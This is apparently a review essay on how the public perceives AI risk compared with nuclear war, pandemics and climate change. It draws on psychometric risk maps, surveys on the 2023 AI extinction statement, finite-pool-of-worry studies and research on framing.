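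Some participants ranked the 30 items by the risk of dying and then gave each a number, starting from 10 for the least risky. Others did the same for benefits. Everyone then judged whether each item's risk was acceptable and, if not, how much safer the item should be. Finally, they rated every item on nine seven-point scales. These covered whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether death is immediate or delayed, how well the people exposed understand the risk, how well science understands it, whether skill or care can prevent harm, how new the risk is, whether it kills people singly or in large numbers, whether it inspires gut-level dread, and how likely an accident is to be fatal.

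The researchers averaged the answers across people, which left a grid of 30 hazards by nine scales. Many of the scales rose and fell together, so they used factor analysis, a statistical method that replaces a set of correlated scales with a few underlying dimensions. Two were enough:

average rating of hazard *j* on scale *k* ≈ *a*ₖ × (dread of *j*) + *b*ₖ × (unfamiliarity of *j*)

Here *a*ₖ and *b*ₖ measure how strongly scale *k* reflects each factor. The dread factor combined catastrophic scale, certain death and gut-level fear. The unknown factor combined newness, delayed effects, involuntary exposure and poor understanding. Each hazard's two scores gave it a position on a map.

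Paul Slovic extended the map of dread and unknown risk to 81 hazards in *Perception of risk* (1987). The higher a hazard's dread score, the riskier laypeople judged it and the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it. The unknown factor was a weaker predictor of how strict they wanted regulation to be. Experts' risk judgments mostly followed estimates of annual deaths.

Nuclear power scored at or near the worst end of the scale for every undesirable trait in the early American studies. Nuclear war was dreaded too, but it was more familiar, presumably because people thought they knew what a bomb does. Genetic engineering, then new, scored very high on unfamiliarity but only moderately on dread. Climate change was not on the 1987 map. The psychologist Elke Weber argued in 2006 that global warming did not frighten people much because its effects seemed delayed, abstract and statistical,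 which would place it low on dread.

Slovic also used the map to explain why people react differently to accidents of similar size. The 1979 Three Mile Island reactor accident caused few if any deaths, but it led to tighter regulation and years of public opposition because people took it as a sign that nobody fully controlled the technology. People don't draw that conclusion about trains from a crash that kills many passengers. If AI sits in the same part of the map as nuclear power, a minor AI accident could change opinion far more than its death toll would suggest.

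*What makes risk acceptable* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the 1978 study in August 2013 with about 80 American online workers and found that the ranking of hazards had barely changed. Handguns had the highest average risk rating at 77, followed by nuclear power at 64, while motor vehicles averaged 50. Dread had more influence than in 1978, and it depended more on whether people chose the risk and could control it. People who feel that companies are imposing AI on them should therefore dread it more than the 1978 study would suggest.

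### Average ratings and individual fears

Dread and unfamiliarity explain why the average person fears reactors more than bicycles. The main objection came from the Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg, who found that they do much worse at explaining why one person fears reactors and a neighbour does not. In his work on nuclear waste, attitudes to the technology and moral values mattered more.

Averaging produces the difference. Suppose that differences between hazards account for a tenth of the variation in individual ratings, and disagreement between people accounts for the other nine tenths. In averages over 100 people, the disagreement shrinks a hundredfold, so the share that hazards explain becomes

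1 ÷ (1 + 9/100) ≈ 92%.

A model that explains a tenth of the variance in individual ratings can explain more than nine tenths of the variance in average ratings. High figures for averages are common in this literature. In *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) collected ratings of 1,004 risks, including AI, and found that nine scales explained 82% of the variance in average perceived risk.

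Defenders of the method answer that Fischhoff and Slovic designed it to explain why societies treat hazards differently, and that average opinion influences laws more than any one person's does. This reply holds when the question is which AI threat models a public finds credible, since that depends on average opinion. But a hazard's place on the map cannot show whether knowing about nuclear war changes an individual's belief in an AI scenario.

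Some people also seem to worry more than others about hazards in general. In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception and Their Differential Association*, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) sorted 5,255 US adults into four groups by their pattern of concern about AI, using responses to a 2024 Pew Research Center survey. The most alarmed group made up 29%. The more concerned a group was about AI, the worse it rated speeding, drunk driving and other road dangers in its own community. Speeding is a familiar hazard, so AI's novelty cannot explain this. Rafe and colleagues think that shared worldviews shape both judgements, but a general tendency to worry, or to choose stronger answers in surveys, would produce the same pattern.

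The two factors are less secure than the map implies. In Hussain and colleagues' ratings, one dimension explained most of the variation, and the second explained only slightly more than the third, fourth or fifth. Ratings of newness were as closely related to the first dimension as to the second. The result also depends on which scales researchers include. *An integrative framework for mapping the psychological landscape of risk perception*, a study of 54 consumer products, added questions about benefit and blame and found three dimensions: benefits, dread and individual responsibility. The original nine scales left out blame, although it is part of every risk narrative.

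### AI on the map

In *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025) compared AI with other digital hazards on the dread and unknown scales. They surveyed 300 Italian workers in April 2025, about half of them in information technology. Participants rated each hazard's overall risk, then answered nine questions that made up the two scales. All scores run from 1 to 7.

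| Hazard | Overall risk | Dread | Unfamiliarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of passwords and bank details | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 |
| Identity theft | 6.28 | 4.60 | 3.36 |
| Malware | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 |
| Phishing | 6.14 | 4.25 | 2.69 |
| Sharing information on social media | 5.35 | 4.26 | 3.56 |
| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 |
| Browsing the internet | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 |

Generative AI was the least familiar of the seven hazards by almost a point. It ranked fourth on dread, and only browsing seemed less risky overall. Carbone and colleagues place it in the quadrant of high dread and high unfamiliarity, where nuclear power also sits. But its dread score is only a little above the middle of the scale, so its profile looks more like genetic engineering's in the 1980s, which was unfamiliar to people but only moderately frightening.

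The same data support Sjöberg's objection. Across individuals, the correlation between dread and overall perceived risk ranged from 0.26 to 0.47 depending on the hazard, and was highest for generative AI. Dread therefore accounted for 7 to 22% of the differences between people in perceived risk. Finding AI unfamiliar was almost unrelated to finding it risky (a correlation of −0.05).

These ratings are weak evidence of how people view catastrophic AI risks. Participants read a definition of generative AI as software that produces text, images and video, with ChatGPT as an example, so they were rating a tool that many of them probably used at work. They were not asked about an AI-designed pathogen or a system that escapes control, and the list of hazards did not include nuclear war or climate change for comparison.

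Unfamiliarity can make a technology seem more dangerous. *A data-driven modeling of public acceptance for fusion energy* reports that respondents rated fusion as riskier than existing nuclear energy (1.53 versus 1.32) and attributes the gap to novelty. But fusion is also a form of nuclear energy, so people may have already dreaded it for that reason and rated it riskier still because it was new. AI does not belong to such an obvious dreaded category, which may be why its unfamiliarity did not make it seem riskier to the Italian workers.

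### AI among fifteen global risks in 2018

An older survey, of 2,000 Americans in 2018, did put AI on a list of 15 global risks that included nuclear weapons and climate change. Respondents rated how likely each risk was to occur within ten years and how much damage it would do, from 0 (minimal) to 4 (catastrophic). Each person rated only some of the risks, so between about 570 and 1,070 people rated each one. Unlike the choose-three lists, this format let people give high ratings to every risk they were shown.

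| Risk | Average likelihood | Average impact |
|---|---|---|
| Natural disasters | 69% | 2.87 |
| Cyberattacks | 68% | 2.85 |
| Conflict between major countries | 60% | 2.68 |
| Failure to address climate change | 56% | 2.25 |
| Spread of infectious diseases | 50% | 2.69 |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 49% | 3.04 |
| Harmful consequences of synthetic biology | 45% | 2.33 |
| Harmful consequences of AI | 45% | 2.29 |

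The two newest technologies in the survey shared last place for likelihood, and only climate change scored lower than AI for impact. These low scores fit the idea that people discount events they cannot easily picture, and they are evidence against the idea that strangeness alone makes a danger more frightening. The survey predates ChatGPT and the pandemic, and American concern about AI has risen a great deal since, so the figures are now useful only as a baseline.

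Respondents gave higher figures for particular AI problems than the 45% they gave for AI's "harmful consequences" in general. Asked how likely each of 13 problems was to affect large numbers of Americans within ten years, they gave average estimates from about 55% to 69%, with surveillance and digital manipulation highest. An arms race with China scored 60%, the same as the problem of keeping AI in line with human values, and the failure of critical AI systems scored 55%. The gap should have been wider if familiarity with the Cold War had made an AI race much easier to believe in than AI going wrong by itself. Unusually, Americans thought autonomous weapons were about eight points likelier to affect people around the world than people at home.

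### Voters and experts on eighteen scenarios

In October 2023, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues surveyed 396 US registered voters and about 120 AI experts on 18 AI scenarios for *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024). The scenarios covered economic harm, ethical harm, misuse, accidents, conflict between states, climate damage from energy use, and existential threats. Respondents used sliders to rate how likely each scenario was within a decade or two and how much damage it would do.

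Voters rated the scenarios as both more likely and more damaging than experts did. The gap was largest for the damage from misuse, such as terrorists using AI-designed biological weapons (a coefficient of 0.60, relative to the other scenarios). Voters also thought misuse somewhat more likely (0.32). Americans already know terrorism from the news, so this is what we would expect if they borrowed earlier risk narratives to judge AI. It agrees with the 2026 Quinnipiac poll, in which more people feared humans using AI than autonomous AI.

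In the same study, voters also rated existential scenarios, such as AI overthrowing governments or causing extinction, as more likely than experts did. The coefficient (0.66) was about twice the one for the likelihood of misuse, even though these are the least familiar scenarios on the list. If experience with older dangers were the main reason voters gave higher ratings, the gap should have been larger for terrorism than for an AI dictatorship. Films may have made the dictatorship easy to imagine, or voters may place their sliders nearer the middle than experts do when they are unsure.

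Voters who thought misuse was likely also tended to think conflict between states was likely, and those who expected conflict tended to expect catastrophe. Experts treated these events as more independent. Voters may have had one story in mind, in which an attack leads to a crisis and then to collapse. But the same pattern would appear if some voters were anxious about every item, as the Pew data on driving suggest.

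Neither sample is strong. The researchers emailed 8,000 authors from three leading machine-learning conferences, and 120 agreed to take part, so people with firm views about AI risk may be over-represented. The voters' answers needed heavy weighting to match the electorate, which left them about as precise as a simple random sample of 140. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say their data cannot show whether voters were alarmist or experts complacent.

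Experts may have moved closer to voters since 2023. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts from machine learning and other fields chose the three of 24 AI risks that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, ahead of concentration of power at 23.5%. Random choice would have given each risk 12.5%, so the experts' concerns varied widely. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among their concerns but only twentieth for severity, a gap the paper attributes partly to how prominent the risk is.

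### German experts and the German public

In a larger comparison, Germans look at first like the reverse of the American voters. For *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany, to each rate 15 of 71 one-line scenarios, some hopeful and some alarming. Participants rated each scenario's likelihood within ten years, risk, benefit and overall value. On a scale from −100 to +100, the public gave the scenarios an average likelihood of 13 and the experts 25. The public saw more risk (35 against 19) and less benefit (−5 against 15).

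The American scenarios were all harms, which probably explains the disagreement. German experts thought scenarios such as AI improving health were more likely than the public did. The German public, like American voters, gave higher ratings than experts to statements that AI will destroy humanity or that humans can no longer control it. Part of that gap may come from how the two groups used the scale. The public's average ratings for the 71 scenarios were closer together than the experts', so they would look high wherever experts thought something very unlikely. The two groups still ranked the scenarios in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.73.

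The public also gave more weight to perceived risk than the experts did. In both groups, perceived benefits influenced whether people welcomed an AI future more than perceived risks did, by a factor of about three among the experts and about two among the public. Reassuring people about the benefits of AI should therefore work less well on the public than experts would expect from their own reactions.

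### Belief in a scenario and demand for rules

The scenarios people dread most tend not to be the ones they find most likely. In the American comparison, both voters and experts rated existential scenarios as more damaging than economic and ethical ones, but far less likely. Weapons of mass destruction, an older and well-known danger, showed the same pattern in the 2018 survey, ranking first of the 15 risks for damage and third from last for likelihood.

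In the German data, too, individuals' fear of AI was closely related to whether they wanted its effects and only loosely to what they thought would happen. People who saw more risk in the AI scenarios valued them much less positively (a correlation of −0.75, or about 56% of the variance), but were only slightly more inclined to expect them (a correlation of 0.21, or about 4%).

Dread of AI plausibly increases support for regulating it, but the evidence is indirect. In the 2018 survey, 82% of Americans agreed that AI and robots need careful management, although they rated AI's harms among the least likely and least damaging of the 15 risks. Such a mild statement is easy to agree with, and the researchers did not ask the same about other hazards. In 2023, voters saw more danger in AI than experts did and also wanted slower development. However, experts' careers in AI could explain both their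 lower fear and their preference for faster development. Despite this difference in fear, more than half of each group wanted treaties, international organisations and non-governmental bodies to manage most of the risk.

On this evidence, AI's place on the map partly predicts how strongly people want rules but is a poor predictor of which scenarios they believe. A single score for "AI" can hardly show which scenarios people believe, because it gives misuse, loss of control, war and job losses the same position. *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2025) adds that researchers have seldom studied how people form their views of AI risk. A better test would have one sample rate each threat model on the nine scales, judge its likelihood, and say how strictly governments should regulate it. Loss of control would probably score highest on both dread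 and unfamiliarity. If the psychometric account is right about rules, and if people also discount what they cannot picture, respondents would want the strictest rules for loss of control even though they found it the hardest to believe.

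## What happens when AI is compared directly with nuclear war, pandemics and climate change

In psychometric studies, people rate each hazard separately and researchers compare the ratings afterwards, whereas campaigners often present the comparison directly to their audience. The best-known example is the Center for AI Safety's statement of May 2023, which placed extinction from AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Such a comparison could make AI seem more serious by association, or it could make AI look minor beside the older dangers. Two American surveys from 2023 come closest to showing which happens.

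### How Americans answered the 2023 statement

On 2 and 3 June 2023, days after the statement appeared, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked American adults about it on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. It analysed 2,407 responses, using a statistical model to adjust them to the make-up of the US population, and estimated that 59% of adults agreed with the statement, 26% disagreed and 12% were neutral. When it asked about support instead of agreement, it estimated that 58% supported the statement and 22% opposed it.

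Respondents could agree without thinking extinction was likely. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 15%. The most common answer was about 1%, and an estimated 13% of adults would have answered exactly zero. About two thirds said that in daily life they worried about AI's negative effects only a little or not at all. These answers are consistent, because a small chance of a very large disaster can be a good reason to take precautions.

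*Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports a second survey, which Rethink Priorities ran to find out why people disagreed with the statement from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). The survey asked 1,101 US adults recruited on Prolific, none of whom had taken the organisation's earlier AI surveys, whether they agreed with the statement and to briefly explain their answer. The analysis covered only the 342 people (about 31%) who disagreed. One researcher sorted their comments into themes, and another reviewed the sorting and coded the comments again. A comment could count towards several themes, but only on the basis of what the person had written.

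| Reason given for disagreeing | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

Of the people who disagreed, 36% named other priorities, which is about 123 people, or 11% of the whole sample. Many of them objected to the comparison. One thought it "a little extreme to compare AI to nuclear war", and another wrote that AI was "not nuclear war bad". Climate change also came up often, although the statement does not mention it. One person expected environmental change to finish off humanity "way way sooner than AI".

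Many people commented that war, disease and climate change were already happening, whereas AI was not yet dangerous. One respondent remembered writing a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity. Rethink Priorities noticed that many people thought they needn't worry now because current AI was harmless, without explaining why there would be time to act later. These comments date from 2023, when it was easier to believe that AI could only take in information and rewrite it, as one person put it. AI agents now carry out long tasks with little supervision, so fewer people may give that reason today.

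The less common objections were mostly about loss of control. People wrote that AI would only do what its programmers told it to, that someone could switch it off, or that it had no emotions and therefore no reason to take over. Comparing AI with older dangers does little to answer these doubts. A few respondents found misuse easier to believe. One thought the danger was governments using AI on their own people, and another called AI a tool that could do harm without causing extinction.

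The survey also found an age difference. Among the younger half of those who disagreed, 43.3% named other priorities, compared with 27.8% of the older half. The older half more often said that AI would not cause extinction (28.4% against 19.1%). The median age in this group was 30, so many of the older half were in their thirties. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that people who grew up with climate change measure AI against it, and it provides little information about people who remember the Cold War.

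The age difference could also be a fluke. If the two halves did not differ, a gap as large as the one on other priorities would appear about three times in a thousand. However, the researchers compared several demographic groups on several themes. With eight themes and three groupings, for example, at least one of the 24 comparisons would produce a result this unlikely by chance about 6% of the time. Rethink Priorities called the analysis exploratory and said larger studies should confirm it.

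### Contrast and assimilation

Comparing something with a reference point can shift people's judgement of it towards that reference or away from it. In a 1958 study, Muzafer Sherif, Daniel Taub and Carl Hovland had people lift small weights and sort them by heaviness. When the researchers added a reference weight equal to the heaviest in the set, people judged the others to be heavier than before, a shift towards the reference called assimilation. When the reference was much heavier than the rest, people judged the others to be lighter, a shift away from it called a contrast effect.

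In 1992 Norbert Schwarz and Herbert Bless offered an explanation of when a bad example makes people judge other things more harshly and when it makes them judge more favourably. German participants who had been asked to think about politicians involved in a scandal trusted politicians in general less, but trusted particular other politicians more. Schwarz and Bless argued that people included the disgraced politicians in their idea of "politicians", which lowered their judgment of the group, but used them as a standard of comparison for other individuals, who then looked better.

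The same account predicts opposite reactions to the 2023 statement, depending on whether people accept that AI belongs in the category of "societal-scale risks". Those who do should find AI more serious for being in that category, while those who don't should judge AI against nuclear war and find it minor by comparison. Rethink Priorities noted that readers could take "alongside" to mean that AI is as important as the other risks, that it is in roughly the same class, or only that it belongs in a wider set of risks to manage. People who read the word as a stronger claim had more reason to reject it.

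Assimilation can occur even in people who reject the statement. One respondent disagreed with it because AI could improve daily life, but still thought AI had damaging power and needed control, "like nuclear weapons". The respondent took the idea of control from the nuclear narrative without agreeing that preventing extinction should be a priority.

These comments suggest that the comparison with nuclear war and pandemics may have led people to reject the statement. Many who rejected it said those dangers were worse, so a statement that didn't mention them might have persuaded more people. If all 123 people who named other priorities had accepted such a statement, disagreement in the sample would have fallen from 31% to 20%.

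The survey cannot support that conclusion, because everyone read the same sentence, and it cannot show how many of the 342 would have disagreed without the comparison. Some almost certainly would have, since about 27 of those who named other priorities also said that AI was not yet a threat, which is a reason to reject the sentence even without the comparison. The sentence did not mention climate change, so the people who brought it up can't have been reacting to its name. The words "global priority" may have been enough to make them think of a ranking.

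The researchers also did not code the comments of survey respondents who agreed, so if the comparison with nuclear war made AI seem more serious to some of them, the published percentages would not show it. And people are not always aware of why they hold a view. A respondent who dislikes alarming talk about technology may cite nuclear war because it seems a respectable reason.

A randomised experiment could settle the matter. Each respondent would read one of three versions of the sentence. The plain version would say only that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The other two would add "alongside nuclear war" or "alongside climate change". The effect of the nuclear comparison would then be

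effect = share who agree with the nuclear version − share who agree with the plain version,

and likewise for climate change. A negative number would be consistent with contrast and a positive one with assimilation.

Measuring agreement alone would not be enough, though, because the three sentences make different claims. Someone could accept the plain version and reject the nuclear one without changing their mind about AI, because the nuclear version makes a stronger claim. After reading the sentence, everyone would also need to answer the same questions about how likely an AI catastrophe is, how much it concerns them and how strictly governments should regulate AI. If the nuclear version reduced agreement but left those answers unchanged, the comparison would be a poor slogan but would not have made the danger less credible.

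The experiment would need about 1,500 people per version to detect a five-point difference, assuming 59% agree with one version and the test has the conventional 80% chance of finding an effect that exists. Testing whether the effect differs by five points between younger and older people would take about four times as many, which may be one reason the age result from 2023 remains unconfirmed.

Rethink Priorities recommended testing messages with and without mention of other priorities. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people, but they compared extinction with nearer AI harms such as job losses. The closest parallel comes from climate research. *Unveiling the global nexus* cites a finding from the COVID-19 pandemic that support for climate action fell when a text presented climate change as secondary to the pandemic. Calling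 one problem secondary to another is much blunter than placing the two side by side, so a side-by-side comparison would not necessarily reduce support for AI measures in the same way.

British polling gives some reason to doubt that the comparison did much damage. Since 2016, YouGov has tracked how many Britons put robots or AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction. Only 5% did so at the start. After the statement made headlines, YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) reported a 10-point rise. People who followed the news had just heard scientists and executives mention AI alongside nuclear war, and more of them chose AI afterwards. ChatGPT had also become famous in the meantime, so the rise may have had little to do with the statement. Still, the rise is hard to reconcile with a contrast effect strong enough to make most people dismiss AI.

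### AI among nine threats in 2023

Pollsters can also ask people to judge AI alongside older dangers without suggesting that they belong together. In YouGov's April 2023 survey, a few weeks before the statement, AI ranked fifth in concern among nine possible causes of extinction.

| Possible cause of extinction | At least somewhat concerned, April 2023 |
|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 66% |
| World war | 66% |
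| A pandemic | 53% |
| Climate change | 52% |
| Artificial intelligence | 46% |
| An act of God | 42% |
| An asteroid impact | 37% |
| A global inability to have children | 31% |
| An alien invasion | 25% |

AI did worse on judged likelihood, where its 44% put it seventh, below asteroids and above only infertility and aliens. Perhaps people reserve some of their concern for dangers somebody could prevent, though the survey did not ask about this.

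Concern about AI was 46% when YouGov listed it beside nuclear weapons and world war, the same as when it had asked about AI alone a few days earlier, so the list made no visible difference. This is a rough check, since the earlier poll also mentioned "profound risks". Dropping that phrase and adding the list could have had opposite effects that cancelled out, but it would take a fairly unlikely coincidence to hide a large contrast effect.

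How often people used AI mattered more to their concern about it than which other threats were on the list. Among those who used AI tools somewhat or very often, 63% were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them, even though the two groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons (70% and 69%). Age may account for part of the gap, because frequent users are probably younger than non-users and YouGov found that adults under 30 were twice as likely as those over 64 to be concerned about AI.

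Nearly half the country rated the danger from AI as likely, but far fewer people put it first in a ranking question from the same month. Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults to pick the most likely cause of human extinction from a short list, and estimated that 42% of the population would choose nuclear war, 8% a pandemic and 4% AI. Because each person could choose only one cause, views of the other risks affected the party split on AI. Republicans were much less likely than Democrats to choose climate change, and an estimated 6% of them chose AI, against 3% of Democrats.

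No pollster seems to have repeated the nine ratings in 2026, although YouGov's *The Rapture poll results* show that it kept using the choose-three list in a survey about the end times. The available 2026 surveys used other questions. In YouGov's *AI poll results* (2026), a survey of 1,099 citizens around the start of April, 54% picked "cautious" and 47% "concerned" from a list of feelings about advances in AI, but the question did not mention extinction. In October, Tangermann (2026), in *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI*, reported a survey in which fear of AI outranked fear of a loved one becoming seriously ill, which compares AI with a private misfortune rather than with nuclear war.

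In September's Quinnipiac University Poll, 73% of respondents were concerned about AI and human survival, which is higher than any of the nine figures from 2023, including the one for nuclear weapons. This doesn't show that AI has overtaken nuclear war, because the two polls differed in wording and method, and world affairs have changed since the 2023 poll. Americans are clearly more worried about AI than they were, but whether AI still ranks fifth is unknown. The same Quinnipiac poll found 86% support for independent safety standards for AI companies, so broad demand for rules does not depend on persuading people that AI is as bad as nuclear war.

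### The finite pool of worry

Older dangers could also weaken concern about AI without anyone comparing them. Elke Weber and others have proposed that people have limited emotional resources for worry, so that becoming more worried about one danger leaves less worry for the rest. This is the finite pool of worry hypothesis. Put as simply as possible, when worry about danger A changes,

change in worry about B = −*k* × change in worry about A,

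where *k* is greater than zero. If the hypothesis is right, a nuclear crisis or a hot summer should make AI seem less worrying, and campaigns about AI should cost climate campaigners some of their audience. A rival hypothesis, affect generalisation, makes *k* negative: fear of one danger spills over and makes people more fearful of others. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* describes the earlier evidence on the two as mixed.

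Support for the finite pool of worry came partly from the 2008 recession, when researchers found that economic worries had displaced concern about climate change. The COVID-19 pandemic allowed a stronger test because it was a new and frightening danger that reached almost everyone at once. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed 2,777 British residents about climate change in April 2019, then resurveyed 1,858 of them in June 2020, after three months of lockdown, for *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change*.

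Opinion on climate change had hardly moved. On three of four questions about how serious it was, the average answer did not change significantly. On the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", it fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Belief that climate change is real and caused by humans rose very slightly. When asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55% of respondents said climate change and 33% said COVID-19. In the United Kingdom, the two were nearly level at 42% and 43%.

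Attention to climate change did fall, however. Evensen and colleagues also collected almost 124 million tweets sent from the UK, and the share containing the word "climate" dropped from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% between March and August 2020. Survey respondents still took climate change just as seriously as before.

In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) also found that as attention to COVID-19 and worry about it rose in the United States, Italy and China, attention to climate change declined but worry about it did not. They concluded that attention may be finite, but that evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited.

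Evensen and colleagues suggested that climate change might have become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry since the earlier research. A danger that people have known about for decades may hold its place when a crisis arrives, while a newer one such as AI may not. The pandemic studies tested an established worry, so they don't show that concern about AI would have survived equally well in, say, 2023. The British study is also limited because a third of the original sample dropped out and the questions measured how serious people thought climate change was, which is not quite the same as how much they worried about it.

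Other studies point towards spillover. In *Risk Perception of the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic*, people who reacted more emotionally to the pandemic also felt more strongly about climate change, thought it more likely to affect them and expected worse consequences. *Credible Threat* found that people saw coronavirus and climate change as similar in many ways, and that those who perceived more threat from either wanted the government to spend more on research to reduce it. These correlations could reflect spillover or only a general tendency to worry. There is also some evidence against spillover. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people, cites studies in which worry about climate change fell during the pandemic and during armed conflicts.

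The distinction between worry and attention helps explain the American answers about AI. In YouGov's 2023 ratings, young adults were the most concerned about AI and also more concerned than older adults about climate change, whereas a finite pool of worry would produce the opposite pattern. Yet in June 2023 Rethink Priorities found that adults under 25 were the most likely to disagree with the statement, though most of them still agreed. The statement was about priority, and people can worry about both dangers but still object to ranking them equally, since moving one problem up a list of priorities means moving another down.

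### Do extinction stories crowd out present harms?

Critics of the 2023 statement made a version of the finite pool argument, saying that talk of extinction distracts the public from harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people on Prolific. Study 1 ran in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, Study 2 in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 in June with 4,800 Americans.

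Each study randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups read five news headlines with short introductions, one group about catastrophic risk from AI, one about its immediate harms and one about its benefits. The control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone consistent across groups. Participants then judged whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

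Reading about extinction made people somewhat more willing to believe that AI could cause it. On a five-point scale, ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm rose by 0.28 in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. On a ten-point scale in Study 3, they rose by 0.31, but that result was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so a few were likely to look significant by chance without the correction.

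If extinction stories distract people from immediate harms, the extinction headlines should have lowered the ratings of those harms. The next table gives the change in those ratings among people who read the headlines, compared with the control group. Corrected p-values are in brackets, and a value below 0.05 is usually taken to mean that chance is unlikely to explain the result.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
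|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1 to 5 | +0.18 (under 0.01) | not asked | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Capability, 1 to 10 | not asked | not asked | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | not asked | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | not asked | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

Six of the seven changes are increases. The exception is perceived impact in Study 2, which fell by 0.42 and only just missed the threshold. Study 3 used the same question with a larger sample, and its result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, so it rules out a fall as large as the one in Study 2. However, each person in Study 2 rated one randomly chosen statement from each category, while each person in Study 3 rated all the statements, which may have encouraged similar answers throughout.

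In every group in Study 3, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones and AI as more capable of causing them, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. The headlines changed opinions by a fraction of a point and did not change that order. These data are from 2024, and Americans have since become more concerned about extinction, but that need not have reduced their concern about immediate harms.

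Participants in the experiments read five headlines once and answered straight away, but a finite pool of worry might appear only after months of coverage, when people have tired of one subject or the news has moved on. Hoes and Gilardi also varied only stories about AI. They asked some participants how important other societal issues were, but their article concentrates on capability, likelihood and impact. To test the finite pool across dangers, an experiment could show people a story about nuclear war or climate change and then measure their belief in AI misuse and loss of control. It would also show whether any drop in concern affected both AI scenarios or only the less familiar one.

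## How films and news frames affect belief in AI dangers

Hoes and Gilardi's headlines were all about AI but emphasised different aspects of it. This choice of emphasis is called a frame. The communication scholar Robert Entman wrote in 1993 that framing means selecting some aspects of a thing and making them prominent, so that audiences favour a particular account of the problem, its cause or its remedy. For example, one report on a new AI data centre might present it as a way to stay ahead of China and another as a strain on the electricity supply, and both could be accurate.

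In theory, a frame differs from new information. The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman describe an attitude as a weighted sum:

attitude to AI = *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + …

Each *v* is how good or bad a person thinks AI is in one respect, such as medicine or jobs, and each *w* is how much that respect counts towards the person's overall opinion. A frame changes the weights. Someone who already expects AI to destroy jobs may become more hostile to it after reading a story about layoffs, without learning anything new. Information changes a *v* or adds another one. The experiments in *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) tested information of this kind, and messages about what scientists agree on increased support for AI. Most news stories, and most of the texts that researchers have tested, supply both information and emphasis.

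An older risk narrative can serve as a frame. Calling AI development an arms race, for example, leads readers to give more weight to rivalry between states and less to medicine, even if they learn nothing about AI from the phrase.

### Which comparisons circulate

*AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, written by Matthijs Maas for the Institute for Law & AI, lists 55 analogies that experts, policymakers and the public have used for AI. It sorts them by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what people use it for, or its side effects. Only a few come from older catastrophes. Nuclear weapons appear as an example of a strategic asset, and weapons of mass destruction as an example of a weapon. Pollution appears twice, and no entry compares AI to a pandemic.

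| Analogy in Maas's list | What it draws policymakers' attention to | Closest threat model |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon, including weapon of mass destruction | Proliferation, laws of war, terrorist attacks | Misuse |
| Strategic asset, such as nuclear weapons | Races between states, proliferation | War driven by an AI race |
| Environmental pollutant | Energy use and the supply chain | Slow harm, though to the climate |
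| Societal pollutant or toxin | Damage to online information | Slow social harm |
| Alien | Incomprehensibility, deception | Loss of control |
| God or demon | A force beyond human control | Loss of control |

The last column is a judgement, not part of the catalogue. It suggests that people who want to describe loss of control have to borrow from religion and fantasy, because there is no historical case of a machine with its own aims. One of Maas's examples of the alien is the shoggoth, a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories.

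Maas also describes how comparisons with asbestos and genetically modified organisms strongly influenced early arguments about nanotechnology. Campaigns against landmines and blinding lasers gained support by dwelling on the injuries, but the same approach worked less well against "killer robots". The catalogue lists analogies that people have used, but it does not record how often they use them or whether audiences find them convincing.

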